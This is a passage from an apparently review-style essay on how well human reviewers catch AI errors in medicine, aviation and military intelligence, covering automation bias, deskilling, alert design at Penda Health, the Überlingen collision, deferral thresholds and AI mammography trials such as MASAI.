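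*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews this literature and rates the evidence of harm as preliminary, because it comes from single studies, simulations and designs with weaknesses. The evidence of benefit in screening is stronger. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common, and the reading workload fell by 44%.

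Both sets of results can be true. The AI in the Swedish trial helped often enough to outweigh any errors it induced, and the experiments with planted errors measure only cases in which the AI was wrong. Those cases matter most to an operator deciding how much to trust a reviewer, because the catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer catches.

### Rare errors and hurried reviews

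Planted errors are also easier to study because they are frequent. In practice, a good model may be wrong in 0.5% of cases, so a physician who reviews 40 renewals a day would see about one error a week. People are poor at finding things they seldom see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did.

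Fleck and Mitroff later found that much of this effect disappeared when people could take back a hasty response. However, the problem persisted among radiologists under working conditions. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added images of 50 known cancers to the ordinary workload of a breast screening clinic over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a test where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

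Rarer errors are another reason a reviewer's catch rate may fall when an operator installs a better model. If the model's error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, the reviewer sees only a quarter as many errors.

Time pressure makes matters worse, and it is hard to avoid because the AI saves time only if reviewing its output is faster than doing the task. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, describes an extreme example. The Israeli magazine *+972* reported that soldiers in the early part of the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for targets suggested by a system called Lavender, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. The magazine's sources said they spent about 20 seconds on each target. The Israeli military disputed the account and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

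Some people may stop checking even when they have time. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on answers even when they knew they were wrong. The nurses at Ohio State, by contrast, mostly did not recognise the bad predictions. A hospital would need different remedies for the two problems, because showing a reviewer that an answer is wrong does not help if she would approve it anyway.

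An operator may also have reasons to keep a weak reviewer. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that the phrase "human in the loop" makes systems sound safe without any evidence that the person changes the outcome. They point out that some rights under European data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". People may therefore lose those rights when a company adds a reviewer, even if the reviewer approves everything.

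### Losing the skill to judge

A reviewer also needs to know enough to recognise a wrong answer, and she learned that by doing the work the AI now does. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to deal with the most difficult situations while taking away the routine practice that prepared them to do it.

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared procedures done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

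The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall. Sánchez calls the result a signal and says the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such losses are. Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built up over years. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the machine to point things out, a habit they could reverse more quickly than a real loss of skill.

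Patients may still be better off while the AI is running. In one randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. The loss matters when the AI is unavailable, or when it misses a growth and the doctor is the only check.

Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. A person who reviews an AI's output depends mostly on skills like these, and scanning a finished answer gives little practice in them.

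### The false intelligence report of 2026

In one military case, an AI's error passed through an organisation full of potential reviewers. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military made plans to intercept the ship.

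Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account of the incident. Armed personnel were preparing to board a ship, and military planes were in the air. Just before the operation, officials "dug deeper" into the intelligence report and found that a special operations analyst had produced it with the help of AI. A chatbot had wrongly identified the ship's cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

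*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how the analyst questioned the chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest, and how the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts to reach its conclusion. The analyst also had AI write up the conclusion in the usual format for such reports, which apparently made it look like ordinary, vetted work. CNN also reported that the military has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

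The account rests on four anonymous sources, two of whom described the preparations to board. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to questions about the incident. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but there isn't enough published detail to confirm it. Nobody has reported whether the analyst had other evidence that the chatbot was wrong, or looked for any. Keating also notes that it is unclear exactly how the analyst reached the conclusion and how officials discovered the error.

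The case is better evidence that the later readers were not independent checks. Everyone who received the report started from the same finished conclusion, and the report's format gave them no reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved. Ten such readers would add little protection, because none of them would be looking at the ship's manifest. Officials found the error when they went back to the underlying intelligence. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating that poor analysts have always failed to explain where their information came from, but that AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of the source.

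### Making reviews stronger

The most direct way to reduce dependence is to have the reviewer record her own judgment before she sees the AI's. The nuclear handbook supports this principle. Swain and Guttmann estimated that a checker misses about 10% of errors in a routine check with written instructions, but only about 1% when she must do something active, such as take a measurement.

Results are mixed on whether people should form their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who committed to an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025), a randomized trial with 70 clinicians, diagnostic accuracy was 85% when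 clinicians saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, 82% when they saw it afterwards, and 75% when they had only conventional resources. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that judging first improves average accuracy.

A reviewer who judges a case before seeing the AI's answer anchors on her own judgment instead of the AI's. Jackson and colleagues cite hospital deployments in which clinicians rejected advice that conflicted with their initial judgment, so the AI did not change patients' outcomes. A hospital that adopts this method therefore needs a rule for disagreements, such as sending them to a third person, as many breast screening programmes do when two radiologists disagree. The method also loses most of the time that the AI saved. One compromise is to hide the AI's answer only in a random sample of cases. Comparing the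 reviewer's misses in that sample with her misses elsewhere would also show how dependent on the AI she has become.

Operators can also insert known errors into the work. Airports do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and tells the screener afterwards whether she caught them. A hospital could plant incorrect prescription renewals, as long as the system blocks them from reaching a pharmacy. If a physician catches 90 out of 100, her catch rate on such errors is probably between 82% and 95%. Without planted errors, the hospital would not know how many errors she missed.

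Planting enough errors to keep reviewers alert takes more work. If 1,000 cases contain ten real errors, raising the share of errors from 1% to 10% would take 100 planted ones, which adds 10% to the reviewers' workload. In a separate condition of the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 16% of tools when 10% of images contained a tool. If reviewers behaved the same way, they would miss 1.6 of the ten real errors instead of three. That may be worth the extra work for chemotherapy but not for skin cream. Planted errors must also resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot only the planted kind.

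Cancer screening has long had limits on volume. In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* exposed laboratories where overworked technicians, some of them paid by the slide, were missing cervical cancers. US rules now allow a technician to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours. Technicians could work faster when computers began to pre-select parts of each slide for review, and in 2013 the American Society of Cytopathology recommended an average of fewer than 70 slides a day for computer-assisted screening. No comparable limit exists for physicians who review the output of language models, and nobody has established what it should be. The right limit will depend on how much of the record physicians must read for each case.

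A system can also show evidence in place of a verdict. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam et al., 2022), clinicians and members of the public responded to calls about mental health emergencies. Instructions from a biased model biased their decisions, but when the model only flagged a risk of violence, they decided much as they did without it. The software in the colonoscopy trials works somewhat like this, since it draws a box around a possible growth and the doctor can examine the tissue directly.

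This approach has limits. In the Ohio State experiment, marks on the data also misled participants when the AI marked the wrong data. A reviewer who sees only the evidence the AI selected can't find what it left out. For a prescription renewal, a safer display would always show the same items, such as kidney function, current medicines and the date of the last examination, regardless of what the AI selected. An ordinary program can retrieve them from the record. The physician with the diabetes patient would then see the blood test before any recommendation.

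## When the AI checks a person's work

An operator can also reverse the order, so that the clinician decides first and the AI raises an alert only if it detects a likely error. With the diabetes patient, the physician would first decide whether to renew the drug. If she renewed it without noticing the blood test, the system would show her the result and prompt her to reconsider.

A clinician's judgment stays more independent when the AI checks her work, because she forms it before there is an AI answer to agree with. The AI's mistakes also do less harm. An error in an AI's draft reaches the patient if the reviewer overlooks it, but when an AI checker overlooks a clinician's error, the patient gets the same care as without the AI, unless the clinician has become less careful because she expects the AI to catch her mistakes.

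The AI is not fully independent of the clinician. It usually works from her notes, so it can't detect a symptom she never asked about, and her reasoning can influence its advice. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes this influence. Designers can reduce it by having the model analyse the facts of the case before it receives the clinician's conclusions, as in one of the study's two workflows.

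### What makes an alert useful

Let h be the clinician's error rate without AI, c the AI's catch rate, and a the share of correct alerts that the clinician acts on. As before, f is the false alarm rate and s is the share of false alarms that lead someone to replace a right decision with a wrong one. Then

residual error rate = h(1 − ca) + (1 − h)fs

Suppose clinicians make 100 errors, the AI catches 80 of them, and the clinicians act on half of those alerts. Leaving false alarms aside, 60 errors remain. A better model that caught 95 errors would leave about 53 if clinicians still acted on half of its alerts. Getting clinicians to act on 90% of the first model's correct alerts would leave 28.

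False alarms can cancel the benefit of the errors an AI catches. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) studies specialists who make a diagnosis before seeing an AI's suggestions. It measures the share of wrong diagnoses they then correct (the correction rate) and the share of right diagnoses they change to wrong ones (the misleading rate). The study calculates net benefit as the correction rate minus the misleading rate, but this can overstate the gain when most initial diagnoses are right. With a correction rate of 30% and a misleading rate of 5%, the net benefit is 25 percentage points. Yet if 90 of 100 initial diagnoses were right, the specialists would correct three and spoil four or five.

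### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested this arrangement on a large scale. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the notes they type to GPT-4o, a model now well out of date. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes three possible responses. A green tick means the model found no concerns. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up means a safety-critical concern, which she must acknowledge before continuing, though she can leave her decision unchanged.

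OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient whose clinician had diagnosed only tonsillitis. A blood test also showed low haemoglobin and unusually small red cells. The copilot, AI Consult, flagged the untreated anaemia, and the clinician added it to the diagnosis.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first ran the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The final version runs whenever the clinician finishes a key field, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines. Penda valued speed over the stronger reasoning of slower models because even good advice is of little use after the clinician has decided.

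Early versions raised too many red alerts over gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold for those gaps but kept red alerts for missing vital signs. It added the green tick after noticing that clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear.

### Fewer errors on paper

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits, and independent physicians graded the records of a sample without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Going by the published figures, the tool lowered the share of visits with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%, and with a diagnostic error from about 35% to 29%. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.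 The grading was also rough, since two physicians who read the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

The tool had much less effect in the first month. Clinicians who had it left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as clinicians without it, for whom the system recorded alerts but didn't show them. OpenAI reports that many clinicians ignored red alerts because they did not realise how important the alerts were. Penda then coached the clinicians who had the tool and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. Their share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while the share for clinicians without the tool stayed near 40%. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4%, which could have been chance, to 13%. Engineers had also made the tool faster and more reliable during the first month, so the improvement can't be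 attributed to coaching alone.

Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the first check came back red also fell over time, from 45% to 35%. The clinicians may have learned to avoid common mistakes, which would be the opposite of the deskilling feared in colonoscopy, or they may have learned to write notes that the model was less likely to flag.

### The randomized trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) measured patient outcomes in a second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

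Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). But the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, which for an event this rare means about 23% fewer failures with AI. The 95% confidence interval was 0.55 to 1.08, or from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase, so the trial did not show a benefit but did not rule out a fairly large one.

Reports of the trial could therefore seem contradictory. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* mentions a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant, while NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) gives the raw rates of 2.2% and 2.0%. These correspond to an odds ratio of about 1.08, slightly worse with AI.

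The two can differ because the trial randomized clinicians, and the share of patients seen with AI varied between clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients saw a clinician without AI and 90 saw one with it. At Zimmerman, 401 saw a clinician without AI and 1,088 saw one with it. If failures are more common at the clinics where AI patients were concentrated, the raw comparison makes the AI look worse than it is. An invented example with two clinics shows the effect.

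| Clinic | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower-risk | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| Higher-risk | 45 of 1,500 (3.0%) | 60 of 2,500 (2.4%) |
| Both | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 72 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The AI prevents a fifth of the failures at each clinic, but the total is higher with AI because more of the patients in the AI group attended the higher-risk clinic. Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for both the clinic and the clinical officer, so differences between individual officers may also have contributed. The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it is based on only 196 failures.

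### Good advice that clinicians did not follow

Expert physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Even if those included all 195 cases of full adherence, the experts considered 521 of the 805 departures from the advice unjustified, though some of the others were surely sensible.

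But the 92% figure doesn't measure how many alerts caught a real error, because safe advice isn't always useful. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, though seldom wrong. One yellow alert prompted her to listen to the heart of a baby who seemed to have a cold, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

The colours carried some information about treatment errors. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red response on treatment, 54% of those that ended yellow and 34% of those that ended green, so a clinician who took a green tick as approval would often have been wrong. The error rate for the choice of tests was around 30% whatever the colour.

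A rise in adherence isn't always a good sign. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 scans after a hospital system introduced AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was reliable, or they may have begun checking less carefully. Mortality did not change, and the rejection rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

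### Why patients did not measurably benefit

The Kenyan trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Its designers sized it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. On the same assumptions, detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take more than 30,000 patients. For rarer events such as hospitalisation or death, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial could need more than 100,000.

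Many patients in primary care also recover whatever the clinician does. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in about half of the visits, yet only about 4% of patients who answered a follow-up call said they were not feeling better. Some outcomes even looked better when care was worse. For example, patients who were prescribed inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they got the drugs they wanted.

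Partial adherence would have weakened any effect further. The trial also began in the same network four days after the first study ended, so some clinicians in its control group had probably already used AI Consult and may have kept what they learned.

A less encouraging explanation is that the notes improved more than the care. Experts rated diagnoses and treatment plans higher when clinicians recorded them with AI, but the trial found no difference in correct antibiotic use, new diagnoses of high blood pressure or the management of malnutrition. A tool that reads notes encourages clinicians to write fuller ones, and a physician who sees only the notes may mistake the added detail for better care.

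### A trial in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial designed to distinguish better notes from better care. At two clinics in Kano, health workers examined 660 patients, drafted a care plan for each, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan if they wished. A physician then examined and treated each patient, and later graded the original and revised plans. For 491 patients, the plans appeared in random order, so the physician could not tell from the order which one had used AI.

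The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and in 95% of visits they said the feedback helped them provide better care. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The revised plans had slightly fewer missing medicines but more unhelpful tests. They added 27 tests for anaemia, only one of which was positive.

University physicians who read the notes for 59 selected patients, without meeting them, found errors in about 63% of the original plans and 48% of the revised ones, a clear improvement. The physicians who had treated those patients saw no significant change. The university physicians were more highly trained and may have been right, since much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure, which can take years to do harm. Still, the disagreement is a reason for caution about the Kenyan gains, which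 were also measured by reading notes.

The health workers were poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones, as measured against the treating physician's plan. They followed 37% of the suggestions that would have brought their own plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. Pressing them to follow more of the advice would have led them to adopt more bad suggestions as well as more good ones. Unlike AI Consult, this system gave feedback on every patient, with nearly four suggestions each, so the finding may not apply to a tool that interrupts only for serious concerns.

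Korom and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is now implementation, because models are already good enough. Penda's experience with coaching supports this, but the Kano trial suggests that the quality of the advice was also a problem, at least with the model and notes used there in early 2025.

### The Überlingen collision

Clinicians usually have time to think about an alert, but pilots may have only seconds, so they need to know in advance whether to obey the machine or the air traffic controller. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) checks the work of controllers, who are responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Equipment on each aircraft exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft come too close, the system warns both crews, and if the danger grows, it instructs one to climb and the other to descend. The pilots carry out these instructions themselves,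 whereas automatic systems act without asking.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was working at two stations while his colleague rested. The Zurich controller had no visual conflict warning because of maintenance, and a controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him by telephone.

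BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the last minute before a Tupolev and a Boeing collided. The Zurich controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision. As they began descending, TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but the captain replied, "He is guiding us down." The controller, who could not see the TCAS instructions, repeated his own. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and reported this by radio, but other transmissions interfered and the controller missed the report. Both aircraft descended and collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

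The fatal collision happened because only one crew followed TCAS. If both had followed it, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. If neither had, the Boeing would have stayed level and the Tupolev would have passed roughly 1,100 feet below it.

BFU named the late instruction and the Tupolev crew's decision as immediate causes, but also found the rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that regulators and manufacturers had interpreted ambiguous international rules differently. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, adds that US rules clearly gave TCAS priority. He also describes a warning 17 months earlier, when two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people nearly collided in much the same way.

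In October 2002, BFU recommended that pilots obey TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so is too dangerous. In 2004 it added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to a TCAS instruction. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets these rules, has since given TCAS priority, and controllers must not try to change an aircraft's path once its crew reports a TCAS instruction. BFU also wanted aircraft to send TCAS instructions to controllers automatically, so that controllers would know when not to intervene.

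### Choosing who prevails

Giving the machine priority suits TCAS because the system performs one narrow task, it does not depend on the controller's judgment, and an unnecessary climb usually does little harm. AI Consult has few of these advantages. It relies on the clinician's notes, covers almost any illness and can recommend a treatment that harms the patient.

A hospital can instead set a rule for each kind of alert. Suppose an alert is right with probability r. Following it prevents harm B if it is right and causes harm H if it is wrong. Following it is better on average if rB is greater than (1 − r)H, or

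r > H/(B + H)

If B is 99 times as large as H, following the alert is worthwhile even if only 2% of such alerts are right. Measuring a sick baby's oxygen again is a response of this kind. Korom and colleagues describe an infant who died after a visit in which AI Consult issued red alerts recommending that the child's breathing and oxygen be rechecked. It is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts, because red alerts did not appear reliably at that stage. A hospital could require clinicians to repeat the measurement before they can close the visit.

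If the alert recommends stopping a drug or changing a diagnosis, the benefit of following a correct alert and the harm of following a wrong one may be about equal. In that case, following it makes sense only if it is right more than half the time. The clinician could keep the final decision but be required to give a reason or consult a colleague. The colleague's opinion is worth more if it is independent. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), clinicians diagnosed 100 cases before and after seeing an AI's answer. Their scores improved, but their agreement on the leading diagnosis also rose from 66% to 77%, which may partly be because they followed the same AI. A colleague who settles a disagreement should therefore examine the patient's data before learning what the AI or the first clinician concluded.

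## Dividing cases between AI and people

When a physician reviews an AI's drafts, or an AI checks a physician's decisions, both work on every case. An operator can save more of the physician's time by letting the AI decide some cases alone and defer the rest to her.

### How deferral works

The AI first gives each case a score, such as its estimated probability of being right. The system then sorts the cases by comparing each score with a threshold. With a threshold of 95%, a prescription-renewal service would issue a prescription scored at 98% and send one scored at 80% to a physician. The operator decides what happens to each group. High-scoring cases might go straight to the pharmacy or to one person for a quick review, and the others to a specialist or to two people working separately.

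The simplest rule looks only at the AI's score. As Mozannar and Sontag (2020) explain in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, early research gave every deferral the same cost, c, and let the machine answer only if its chance of being right was at least 1 − c. That rule ignores who receives the case. Mozannar and Sontag compare the AI with the person instead, so that the system defers a case if

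P(person is right) − cost of asking > P(AI is right)

Both probabilities are for that particular case. The cost is in the same units, so a cost of 0.02 means that the operator would have a person take up to 50 cases to prevent one error. If the physician has a 95% chance of being right about a renewal and the AI has a 90% chance, the system should defer to the physician. If the AI has a 60% chance and the physician has a 55% chance, deferring would make an error more likely, and it may be sensible to order another test.

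Developers can only estimate these probabilities, using past cases for which they have the person's decision and the right answer. The person's chance of being right is harder to estimate, because she may have information that the AI lacks, such as what the patient told her. The system then has to predict when that information will matter without having it.

A developer can also train the AI to suit the person it works with. Mozannar and Sontag give an abstract example with two groups of cases that one simple model cannot learn to classify together. If the expert is always right about the larger group, the model should learn the smaller one and leave the larger to her, even though this lowers its accuracy when it works alone. A team may therefore do better with a model that is less accurate on its own. However, a model trained this way would be a poor backup if the expert were away, because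 it would do badly on her cases.

### Choosing the threshold

Coverage is the share of cases the AI decides itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Researchers also use these measures for language models that decline to answer some questions.

In an invented example, an AI deciding all 1,000 renewals would get 50 wrong, and a physician deciding them all would get 39 wrong. The AI does better on the easy cases and the physician on the hard ones. The operator raises the threshold step by step, so more of the low-scoring cases go to the physician.

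| Cases passed to the physician | Coverage | AI's errors | Selective risk | Physician's errors | Total errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 50 | 5.0% | 0 | 50 |
| 50 | 95% | 26 | 2.7% | 10 | 36 |
| 200 | 80% | 8 | 1.0% | 25 | 33 |
| 500 | 50% | 2 | 0.4% | 34 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0 | none | 39 | 39 |

Selective risk, the AI's error rate on the cases it keeps, falls as the physician takes more cases, until the AI has none left. But total errors are lowest when she takes 200. If she takes another 300, she makes nine errors on those cases, where the AI would have made six. An operator who reports only selective risk can make almost any system look safe by letting it keep just the easiest cases.

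The best number of cases to defer also depends on the burden of asking the physician. Raising the number of deferred cases from 50 to 200 prevents three errors, so the physician handles 50 more cases for each error prevented. That is worthwhile only if the burden of asking about one case is less than 0.02 times the harm of an error. A clinic with a fixed number of staff may not have this choice, and would set the threshold to defer only as many cases as its staff can handle.

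### Where deferral goes wrong

Deferral cannot catch errors that the AI makes confidently. With 80% coverage in the example, eight wrong renewals score above the threshold, and no physician sees them. The renewal for the patient whose diabetes drug has become dangerous could be one of them if the model overlooked her blood test. People can find such errors before they do harm only by checking some of the cases the AI keeps. A random sample of 300 would contain about three errors, which is enough to show roughly how large the problem is.

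People also receive a harder mix of cases than before. The physician in the example is wrong in 3.9% of all cases, so a hospital might expect her to make about eight errors in the 200 she receives. She makes 25, because the AI handles the cases she would have found easy.

A person's reliability can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops. Their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues therefore model a person's chance of being right as depending on the time as well as the case. Their system tracks the person's recent accuracy and decides more cases itself when that accuracy falls.

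This did better than a fixed rule in tests, but the experts were simulated. A real system would get feedback on the person's accuracy only from cases that it deferred and somebody later verified, and verifying a possible cancer can take months. A hospital could also respond to the same evidence by giving its radiologists a break.

Individual radiologists also differ in how often they accept AI findings. In Goldsmith-Pinkham's study of AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs, some rejected half of the AI's positive findings while others accepted nearly all of them. A threshold that suits the average radiologist may therefore suit few of those who receive the cases.

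Thresholds can also become outdated. If a clinic buys a new scanner and the model becomes more confident on its images without becoming more accurate, the model will keep cases that it used to defer, and nobody will see them. A software update can have a similar effect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that Norwegian radiologists had found at screening, and the newer version to 93.5%. This was an improvement, but a score of 10 no longer meant the same thing.

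Operators can watch for changes in the share of cases on each side of the threshold. But a steady share is only partly reassuring, because the error rate within each group may have changed.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial, is the largest randomized test of sorting cases by AI score. Its improvements in cancer detection and workload were mentioned in the section on human review. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

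At least one person read every mammogram, so strictly speaking the AI's coverage, the share of cases it handled alone, was zero. The AI determined whether each mammogram had one reader or two. Standard reading takes 200 readings for every 100 women. The AI group needed 44% fewer, or about 112, which implies that roughly 12 of every 100 mammograms had two readers and the other 88 had one.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of the last screening. Some of these cancers grow after the screening, but readers missed others that were already visible. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 105,934 women, 19 of whom were excluded from the analysis.

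| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The AI arrangement narrowly met the standard the investigators had set before the trial for non-inferiority (being not unacceptably worse), which required ruling out an increase of 20% or more.

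The Lancet trial of AI mammography did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, and if the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 41% of the time. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* presented the reduction as established, while a European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, describes it as nonsignificant.

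The rise in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance, but some of it may come from finding cancers that would never have caused symptoms. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the rise in cancers found at screening, from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000, would have raised sensitivity to about 78%, accounting for about two-thirds of the gain. However, Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless.

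MASAI removed the second reader from most mammograms and kept one where the risk was highest. The Norwegian comparison suggests why this could work. The older AI version in that comparison, which MASAI also used, gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of cancers found at screening. If it performed similarly in Sweden, two radiologists would still have examined nearly nine in ten of the cancers that radiologists can find, with little more than half the readings. But the same version gave a score of 10 to only 45% of interval cancers. The other 55% would have gone to a single reader, although some of them could not have been seen on the image.

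The trial cannot separate the effect of sorting the mammograms from the effect of marking suspicious areas. A hospital that copied the sorting but left out the marks would be using a method that MASAI did not test.

According to Sánchez, the investigators also ran an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 participants, in which screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. The difference was not quite statistically significant, and they presented it only as evidence that detection had not declined.

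Another way to save readings is to replace one of the two radiologists with AI for every woman. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, with a confidence interval from no difference to 9% more. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review that covers both trials, advises against pooling their results because the trials were designed to answer different questions. The trials also can't show which arrangement is better, since each compared its own with ordinary double reading.

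### Germany's safety net

The German study PRAIM used AI scores but kept both radiologists who read each woman's images. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. If either radiologist saw something suspicious, they discussed the case with a senior colleague and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

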